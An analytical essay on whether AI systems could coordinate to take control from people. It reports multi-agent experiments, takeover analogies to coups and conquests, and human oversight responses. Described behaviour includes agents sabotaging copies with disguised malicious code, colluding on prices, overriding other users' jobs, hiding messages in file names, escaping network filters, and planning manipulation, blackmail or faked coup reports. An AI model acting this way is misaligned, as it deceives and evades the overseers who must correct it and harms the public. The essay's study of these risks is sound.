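In one of Anthropic's examples, 30 agents started at the same time to build a computer game, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They flooded it with programs that retried 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

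The harm from crowding is easier to measure in traffic. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads after receiving a routing tip. They warned some groups, in one added sentence, that others might follow the tip. Those agents avoided the recommended road, leaving it nearly empty, and jammed the other. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all end up on one road.

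When Ezaki and colleagues mixed agents with people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. In a contest between people and machines, people who have learned that a thousand machines will all react in the same way can prepare for that reaction.

The remedy may be as simple as giving each agent a different number. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide themselves among eight jobs without arranging who would do which. The agents in a group received no number, the same number or different numbers. Sol groups completed an average of 6.00 jobs with no number, 5.12 with the same number and 7.25 with different numbers. Gemini groups averaged 5.04, 5.50 and 7.25. Out of 24 groups in each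 condition, nine Sol groups and 13 Gemini groups finished all eight jobs when the numbers differed. When the numbers were the same, no Sol group and only one Gemini group did.

The numbers contained no instructions, so they must have helped by giving the agents a reason to choose differently. Agents in the real world usually already have something similar, such as an account name or a machine's serial number. Not every model can use such identifiers, though. Haiku, a small Claude model, made the same choice in every condition.

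### When nobody is responsible

Another problem is that when agents divide up work, each may look after its own part while none looks after the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this with Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. The models' main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

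No program could both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and stay within budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95 per cent meant treating at least 27. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to either miss patients or overspend, and Srinivasan and colleagues compared the choices of a single agent with those of a team of nine. The team consisted of a project manager, which split the work into eight parts, and eight programmers, which could not talk to one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

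The teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The drop was about 35 points for Opus 4.6, 36 for Opus 4.7, five for Opus 4.1 and one for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. More capable models therefore didn't consistently make better or worse teams.

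Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a crowd to leave an emergency to others. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did all three less often. After adjusting for these behaviours, the estimated gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to about four. This is a statistical association, and it was much weaker on the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

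Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best results came from having the manager write a safety document for everyone and putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's code, much as human organisations appoint safety officers.

These results suggest that agents conspiring to take control might neglect goals assigned to none of them in particular, such as staying hidden, if each attended only to its own part. But the same habit would make agents less likely to stop a conspiracy they had stumbled into. An agent that would refuse to do something terrible alone might carry out one small part of it and assume that the rest was someone else's responsibility.

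### Agents with different masters

The agents in the sepsis experiment were all meant to pursue the same goal. Most agents work for separate people, whose wishes conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well such agents share, using 77 scenarios in four settings. In one setting, between four and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs to run overnight, and the shared computing budget was too small to run all the jobs. The measure was the value of the finished work as a fraction of the best possible result.

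| Model | One agent serving everyone | Separate agents that could talk | Separate agents that couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Olson would have predicted a similar fall among people. The reasons may differ, though, because nobody knows whether these agents were leaving the work to others or were unsure what to do.

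Some agents cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent. The GPT models and Qwen, a Chinese model, did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, which suggests that the agents responsible sometimes got more done for the group while overriding the interests of individual users.

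Being able to message one another didn't always help the agents. In a setting where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 69.5 per cent of the time when they could message one another and 81.0 per cent when they couldn't. Those that couldn't were still able to read shared patient notes, which may have given them enough information. In a third setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request. Somebody almost always sent the request to the agent that made the final booking, but in a third to a half of cases that agent booked before reading it.

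Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each failure. Adding an agent to direct the others improved computing teams of every size. In the clinic, three clear instructions raised Opus 5's success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the 84.3 per cent that a single agent achieved for all the patients. In the booking task, blocking the final step until the agent had read its messages helped. The remedies differed between settings, and each came from researchers who had watched the agents fail and could try again. Machines planning a takeover would need to find the right remedy themselves, ideally before any failure that people would notice.

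### A war between copies

An experiment by Anthropic offers evidence that machines do not automatically side with one another, even when they are copies of the same model. The company had three copies each translate the same program into a different programming language, without telling them that the others existed. The copies worked on a shared machine for four hours, and Anthropic repeated the experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

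The copies quickly treated the obstruction as deliberate and fought back. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs, and planted malicious code disguised as another agent's work. One Opus 4.8 instance named its script to look like a system monitor. In most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one copy won by force or the conflict never ended.

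Newer models behaved differently. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes one copy first locked the others out and then let them back in. The copies worked out that their orders conflicted, apologised, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. In several runs they held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. The instance translating the program into Rust had quietly favoured measures on which Rust would do well.

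Shared training didn't prevent a war when instructions clashed, but at least one recent model could usually negotiate peace. That success is also worrying, because agents that can set aside their users' orders to keep a bargain with one another have one of the skills a conspiracy would need.

Copies can also damage one another's work by accident. Mowshowitz recounts a case from Anthropic's risk report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a sensitive computing cluster. Nobody was monitoring them. The company discovered the activity because the agent deleted several other jobs, apparently by mistake. A similar mistake could expose a rogue deployment as easily as a confession could.

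### Colluding without a conspiracy

Agents cooperate much more readily when each gains immediately. Anthropic had between three and eight agents run competing shops that sold the same product and bought it at the same wholesale price. In theory, the cheapest shop wins all the customers, so competition should push prices close to cost. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public price list.

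The agents coordinated without communicating, so there would be no incriminating message to find. But the task made coordination easy. Every agent could see the others' prices, any agent that undercut the rest could expect them to respond in the next round, and a mistake lost only a little profit. Agents plotting to take control could not look up who had joined, and they might not get another round in which to respond to defectors or recover from a mistake.

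The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 are the best real example of machines acting together against the rules. According to Anderson, they compromised a software store and created a hidden message board there by writing to one another in file names. They called themselves a "swarm" and shared methods of attack, so agents could use exploits they might not have found alone. One reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI cleared the board once without realising what it was, but the agents eventually set it up again. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

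Britain's AI Security Institute saw something similar in its own tests, where instances of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. But in each of the incidents that Anthropic examined that September, a single Claude instance acted and never tried to coordinate with others.

Each OpenAI agent was seeking the answers to its own test, and passing on an exploit required almost no sacrifice, so Olson's problem hardly arose. OpenAI had also switched off some monitoring for these tests, which made joining less risky. Anderson adds that an agent probably wouldn't have found the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the swarm may have attracted agents that were already willing to cheat more than it corrupted others.

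Anderson thinks swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, because agents usually seek help only when their goals are too ambitious to achieve alone. He describes the evidence as mixed. The OpenAI swarm never pursued a goal more ambitious than getting the answers.

He also describes a danger that doesn't require secrecy. Many agents work in the same places, such as a company's shared code repository. If something there led one instance to misbehave, it might affect all the others that read it, and they could turn against people at the same moment without ever having made a plan that someone could leak. But without a plan they would also have no division of labour, and identical agents are bad at improvising one. They might do a great deal of damage quickly and still be unable to govern.

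### Would rival models join in?

Karnofsky expects the AIs of rival companies and governments to side with one another, so his argument requires different models to cooperate, not only copies of the same one. Experiments so far offer little evidence either way, because most of them put copies of the same model together.

Models from different developers would probably find it harder to act together than copies of one model would. Their training differs and they may have different goals, so they would again have to agree on how to divide the gains. A model also can't predict what a differently trained model will do by considering what it would do itself. And it could report the plot to people, who might reward it. In the mutiny example, this is like each participant being less sure that the others will join and having more to gain by staying loyal.

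A machine would also have to judge whether a supposed ally was lying. Anthropic tested this by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody had warned the agent to compare the reports, but it could catch the liar by doing so. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. People trying to infiltrate a group of conspiring machines would find some models much easier to fool than others.

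The pricing experiment, however, shows that agents with separate interests can collude when all of them profit. Developers are also working to make agents better at cooperating. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) pointed out that many groups of agents then relied on elaborate written prompts, and argued that developers would replace these with training. OpenAI believes that training of this kind, which teaches an agent to take orders from another agent, helped to form the swarm. Srinivasan, Paliskara and their colleagues measured weaknesses that customers would pay to have fixed, so these weaknesses are unlikely to protect people for long.

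Cooperation among capable machines may not be necessary. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage. As Anderson describes it, the group had Claude break the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents, which carried them out without seeing the whole. A single machine could plan a campaign the same way. The agents doing the work would not know the plan, so they would not have to keep it secret or decide whether to join.

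This would leave the planner to do all the coordinating itself. It would have to know enough about every part of the plan to divide up the work, and make each part look innocent to an agent that might ask what it was for. But it could also give parts to people. Somebody who rents out a warehouse or assembles a circuit board may know no more about the plan's purpose than those Claude agents did.

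## Would people help, resist or hand over control?

People could supply much of what machines lack. A mechanic can fix a pump that no robot can reach, a dispatcher knows which customer is about to go bankrupt, and a general already commands an army. But each of them could refuse to help or call the police. Machines might not have to persuade anyone if people had already put them in charge of the pump, the customers and the army for ordinary commercial or military reasons.

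### Pay, threats and promises

Paying people is the simplest way to get their help, as long as the job looks ordinary. A builder who lays the floor of a server hall doesn't ask what the servers will compute. But if the client asked him to keep the police out of the building, he would want to know much more, and most people would refuse at any price.

For jobs like that, machines would need people to help knowingly. Karnofsky suggests on Cold Takes that AIs could recruit them by manipulating them, by blackmailing or otherwise threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well once AIs were in charge. He thinks threats might even work on political leaders and the heads of companies that run large numbers of AIs.

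A threat gives its victim a reason to want the blackmailer caught. A minister might do a small favour to hide an affair, but as the demands grew, admitting to the affair would start to seem better. Promises are weak because nobody could make the machines keep them once they no longer needed the minister. They could pay her in advance, but then she could take the money and report them.

People who shared a cause with the machines would be more reliable. A few might believe machines deserve to be free. Many more might want AI to help their party, company or country beat its rivals, and they would probably think they were the ones using it. A general who let an AI plan his coup wouldn't think he was betraying humanity, and he might not notice that the AI was making the decisions until he tried to overrule one.

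### Can a machine win over strangers?

Lee doubts that AI will have superhuman powers of persuasion. In replies to readers of his essay on Understanding AI, he argued that people are easiest to persuade when they trust and feel connected to the person talking to them. He also thinks persuasion works better in person than by phone, and better by phone than by text. An AI starts with no friends and can't meet anybody in person, so he expects it to have a huge disadvantage in recruiting people for a takeover.

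*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. Models told to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by about 8.3 points more than a control condition did, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, which is evidence against the idea that a machine would win people over by finding each person's weakness.

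These models were not compared with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

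The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

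Lee was therefore wrong to expect a huge disadvantage, at least in written conversations between strangers. But the experiment involved only strangers, so it didn't test his main point, which was about trust. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have no such advantage over people the audience already knows. A soldier deciding whether to join a mutiny would probably ask his friends in the barracks, whatever a chatbot had told him.

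The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Such fading could ruin a conspiracy if a member returned to her old opinions after six months.

An AI assistant that somebody uses every day might have more influence than an unfamiliar one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built such an assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. Users' trust in it rose slightly over the first four weeks. The assistant then began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and without telling them what it was doing.

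Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved opinion in a comparison group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a yes-or-no vote, these shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points.

The hidden campaign failed mainly because it had too few opportunities to make its argument. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40 per cent of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never heard the argument. An AI that keeps its persuasion secret has little effect. It could raise the subject itself, but arguing openly would give people a chance to object. Users noticed in May 2025 when the chatbot Grok inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

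### From agreement to action

A takeover would need people to act, and changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked AI models to persuade 14,779 British adults to support real causes, including by signing petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

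The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Facts were best at persuading people who disagreed, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A machine looking for helpers would therefore do better to search for sympathisers than to try to convert opponents.

Signing a petition requires no sacrifice, though. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The closest test so far is the contest with the canvassers, in which participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7. That is an impressive result against professionals, but giving up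 21 pence is a far smaller sacrifice than risking prison.

Average effects are a poor guide to recruitment, because a conspiracy needs only a few committed people. If a machine approached ten million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have 100 recruits. But if only one in a thousand of the others reported the approach, the authorities would receive about 10,000 reports. A machine could avoid being reported by choosing its targets carefully, which requires knowing a lot about them, or by asking only for help that looked innocent.

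### Why soldiers join a coup

A few recruits with tanks would matter more than a hundred with rented warehouses. Military coups are the best-studied cases of small groups getting control of armed forces they couldn't have beaten in a fight.

For *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each officer tries to join the side he expects the others to join. The politics site Good Authority contrasts this with two more familiar ideas, that the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election. If Singh is right, weak and unpopular plotters can succeed by convincing the army that they have already won, which is why plotters seize the radio station.

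In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) recounts Singh's example of the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, who opposed them. But Yeltsin's supporters spread the word that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to believe that their soldiers wouldn't obey, and at the last moment called off their attack on the parliament.

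An AI might be able to start a coup without an army of its own, or even one real supporter, by imitating a hundred commanders who each report that their unit has joined. It could also work through a human leader, preferably a senior one, since Singh found that coups led by generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers.

But officers don't always believe what they're told. On 20 July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler told the rest of the army that everyone was with them. Orbach writes that once the radio announced Hitler was alive, the claim was no longer credible and even supporters began to desert. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* describes a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters. Singh's evidence also has gaps, since his data stop in 2000 and seven of his eight detailed cases come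 from Ghana.

Coup plotters can no longer control the news by taking over one building. In Turkey in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks. A machine could flood every channel with forgeries instead of silencing its opponents. But people who knew that half the messages were fake might stop believing any of them, including an announcement that the coup had succeeded.

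The comparison with coups is weakest on what happens afterwards. Officers on both sides of a coup are usually reluctant to shoot because they belong to the same country and want to rule it intact. After a coup, the clerks and policemen go back to work for a new president. They might not do so for a machine, and even if they did, the machine would control only one country. Singh's theory, however, depends on there being soldiers to persuade. If an army's weapons were mostly drones run by AI, the machines would need to convince far fewer people.

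### Small forces with large alliances

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) says he isn't a historian, but he thinks three conquests show that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally defeat a vastly richer opponent. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later the Aztec capital had fallen. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Europeans, took enough ports by 1513 to give Portugal a hold on Indian Ocean trade.

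Cortés defeated the Aztecs mostly because he had local allies. At the final assault on their capital, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight. He suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans in which the side with AI advisers wins, but somehow the advisers are giving the orders by the end.

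In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo rejects the popular story that 500 Spaniards toppled the Aztec empire. The people of Tlaxcala and other groups fought the Aztecs because they saw a chance to change the political order in their own favour. They had armies, food and grievances long before Cortés arrived. An AI might find similar allies in a country that was losing a war, or in a political movement that expected to lose every election. But it would depend on human quarrels that it hadn't created and couldn't fully control.

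Kokotajlo's examples differ in both circumstances and aims. Plague struck during both of the conquests that brought down empires, the Incas had been fighting a civil war, and many of the Aztecs' subjects were ready to rebel. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such disorder might be necessary, then withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He points out that Afonso succeeded without plague or civil war, but Afonso was also the only one of the conquerors who wanted just ports rather than an empire.

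The Inca emperor apparently did not know that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage, so Pizarro could do the same to him a decade later. Today, the second government would have seen on television how the first one fell. The Spaniards also later broke their treaties with the allies who had made them rulers. Anyone considering a machine's promises could look up that precedent.

The Spaniards took much longer to secure their conquests than to make them. In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, one participant noted that they at first left local elites in place and worked through them, and that the last native rebellion in Mexico ended only in 1933. Another asked why no empire had ever covered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that distance, language and weakening loyalty make large empires harder to hold. Distance and language would hinder machines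 much less, but machines would still need to find the local elites and give them a reason to stay loyal.

### Who would switch the machines off?

People who wanted to stop a takeover would face a collective action problem of their own. Somebody would have to notice the threat, enough others would have to agree that it was real, and whoever ran the machines would have to turn them off. At each step, the person best placed to act might lose by doing so. A company that reports its own agents' misconduct risks being sued. A company that stops training when others don't bears all the losses, while its rivals catch up and the rest of the world gets most of the benefit.

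Agreement is hard because early evidence is usually ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in rules that don't work if they act too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. A machine could avoid a reaction without hiding everything, as long as it left enough doubt for a committee to ask for more evidence.

People can at least use courts, regulators and armies to force one another to act. The events of 2026 give some idea of how quickly those institutions and the companies can respond to AI.

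After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI halted some of its most advanced work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release, and a longer pause for its largest planned run. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work continued. The company also extended its monitoring to previously unmonitored training runs, and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever it monitored.

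The safeguards OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack soon proved insufficient, as Jeremy Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed the model couldn't get onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then suspended all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

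Companies do sometimes pause, as OpenAI and then Anthropic did within two months. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't simply take advantage of OpenAI's pause. In August, Anthropic said that it didn't need to slow down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported. But on 2 September, Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training.

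These pauses are weaker evidence that companies would make sacrifices for everyone's benefit. Both companies' models had broken into other people's computers, so the companies had selfish reasons to stop until they could prevent it from happening again. The pauses lasted weeks, and neither company lost its position. No rule obliged them to stop. OpenAI has promised to halt further development of any model that reaches its "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the promise is voluntary (Fortune, 2026). In August OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. The company itself decided what its promise required, and it continued some of Astra's training under stricter security.

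Governments can force companies to act rather than rely on their promises. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. It did this with export controls and needed no new legislation. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode as part of a licensing system that exists in practice though not in name. In this case, however, the company complied and the models did not resist. Withdrawing a product from customers is also easier than stopping agents that have copied themselves to computers abroad, and no government can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

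A government can't respond to an attack it doesn't know about. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of this only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether the delay was in noticing the breach or in reporting it, an agent with a more harmful goal would have had about three months before the government could respond.

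These cases suggest that people are slower than their equipment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI set out in August, an alert should go out within 30 minutes after the system finds something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the work. A decision to pause a whole class of training took days, and news of the breach took months to reach Canberra. Stopping jobs faster would help little if the delay is in finding out about a problem or deciding what to do.

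In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to do the slow work of building an "Off Switch" in advance. This would consist of the laws, institutions and technical means to halt advanced AI development anywhere in the world. They accept that people disagree on whether to use it, but think that even those who doubt the danger should want the option. An Off Switch is technically plausible for now because the most advanced training needs many thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Getting rival governments to agree is harder. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, but supporting such an agreement is much easier than being the first to give something up for it.

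### AIs on the human side

People could use other AIs to help them resist. One reader of Lee's essay on Understanding AI observed that any AI trying to win people over would have to compete with other AIs, which people direct. A bank's AI could flag strange payments, and a newspaper's could expose forged broadcasts. If machines that had escaped human control held 1 per cent of the world's computing power, people could use the other 99 per cent to search for them.

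OpenAI already uses AI to monitor its models. In the system it described in August, small detectors read a model's internal activity for every word or part of a word it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI investigators. A detector doesn't have to be as capable as the system it watches. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

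Defending AIs can provide this protection only if they don't side with the attackers, as Karnofsky fears they might. Even if they stay loyal, people still have to act on their warnings. The more of its defence a country hands to AI, the worse off it would be if trusting it turned out to be a mistake.

### Authority without a seizure

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the computer scientist Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in detail that passive loss of control could happen. They say institutions serve people partly because of voting and law, but also because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. Someone whose work is necessary can strike, emigrate or refuse an order, and those in charge have to take this into account.

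If AI did the work more cheaply, this pressure would weaken. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and most of its security from AI systems would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Something similar already happens in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence in one area, their losses in others get worse. Companies that no longer depended on workers could use their wealth to change the law in ways that made it easier to do without workers. Competition would put any firm or country that turned back alone at a disadvantage.

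Delegation would give machines that tried to take control what they would otherwise have to steal or learn. Suppose a port hires an agent to schedule its cranes. The agent needs access to the records, the cameras and the harbour master's messages, and after a year it has learned which haulier never turns up on a Friday. It also needs permission to spend money, so the port gives it an account and the right to sign contracts. The agent now has both local knowledge and legal authority, and the port can't easily take them back if its old schedulers have left.

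Even if all this is true, power might pass to the machines' owners rather than to the machines. A few people with obedient machines could dominate everyone else, which would be a disaster for most of humanity, though some people would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition would constrain the owners too, since an owner who overruled good machine advice would lose to one who followed it. That is plausible for firms in a crowded market, but less so for a monopoly or a dictatorship, which could ignore good advice for years and survive.

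### How fast will people let go?

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute both how fast this process will go and where it will end. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use them, and they expect the last step to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around the new motors. In hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill, regulation and caution slow adoption further.

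Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without supervising its every action, using engineering methods such as limiting what a system has permission to do, auditing it, and fitting circuit breakers that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways, and they think companies will want this because a machine that nobody can control is a bad product.

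So far people have taken up AI quickly, but mostly for small jobs. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population used it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the figure was probably below 10 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that using AI is different from depending on it, and they cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

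Inside AI companies, the change has been much faster. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate is less certain than a count because it relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports that the company told investors each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

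The last figure makes it doubtful that engineers can still supervise code the way they used to. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, and to read them all in eight hours she would have to read more than nine lines a minute without a break. In practice she must check samples, rely on automatic tests, or have another AI review the code. Narayanan and Kapoor would count all of these as legitimate forms of control. They may well be enough for ordinary bugs, but they are less reassuring against a system that can work out which lines she reads.

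Each side may be right about different kinds of organisation. Software companies can hand over a task to machines in an afternoon, and AI developers have the strongest reasons to do so. Power stations, ports and armies change slowly, and a machine would need them to govern. If that difference lasts, machines could gain great influence over how companies build AI while people still ran most of the physical world. But a slow handover protects people only if they can still reverse it. For example, a hospital whose computers fail can go back to paper for a week if it still has its old staff, but if it let them go five years earlier, it may have nobody who remembers how.

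## Could machines keep themselves running without people?

A hospital that has let its old staff go depends on its computers, but those computers also depend on people to fuel power stations, replace broken pumps and make new chips. As long as people do this work, machines that killed everyone would soon stop running, and machines that took control without killing everyone would have to keep people working.

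### What would stop first?

An AI runs on data-centre chips that need constant electricity and cooling. The chips also wear out. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimates that a graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI models, lasts about five to seven years. Making new chips requires specialised mines for very pure quartz, factories that produce silicon wafers, and lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto the wafers. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are in different parts of the world, so the supply chain also needs ships, lorries and aircraft.

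If everyone vanished tonight, the electricity would probably fail first. Coal and gas stations need fuel and staff, and grid controllers have to match supply and demand second by second. Data centres have backup generators, but typically only enough diesel to run the chips and their cooling for a day or two. A data centre beside a hydroelectric dam might run for weeks or months, until it was stopped by a fault that a technician could have fixed in an afternoon. The models would still be stored on disk, but nobody would be there to restart them.

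The chips, which are the hardest part to make, would last longest. Machines that could keep the power on would therefore have a few years to start making chips before their hardware wore out. That is a short time if Lee is right that the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories without the people who work there now.

### A population that needs nobody

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" for a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power supplies, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

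Growing without people would be harder for machines than staying switched on. They might at first fit more copies onto the same chips by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. They would then need new mines, factories and power stations. To keep growing, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry.

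The definition covers what people have let machines do as well as what machines can do. An AI might be able to run every power station in a country, but if people were still running them when they died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots in time to save the grid. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate as fast as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the industry by more than a couple of years.

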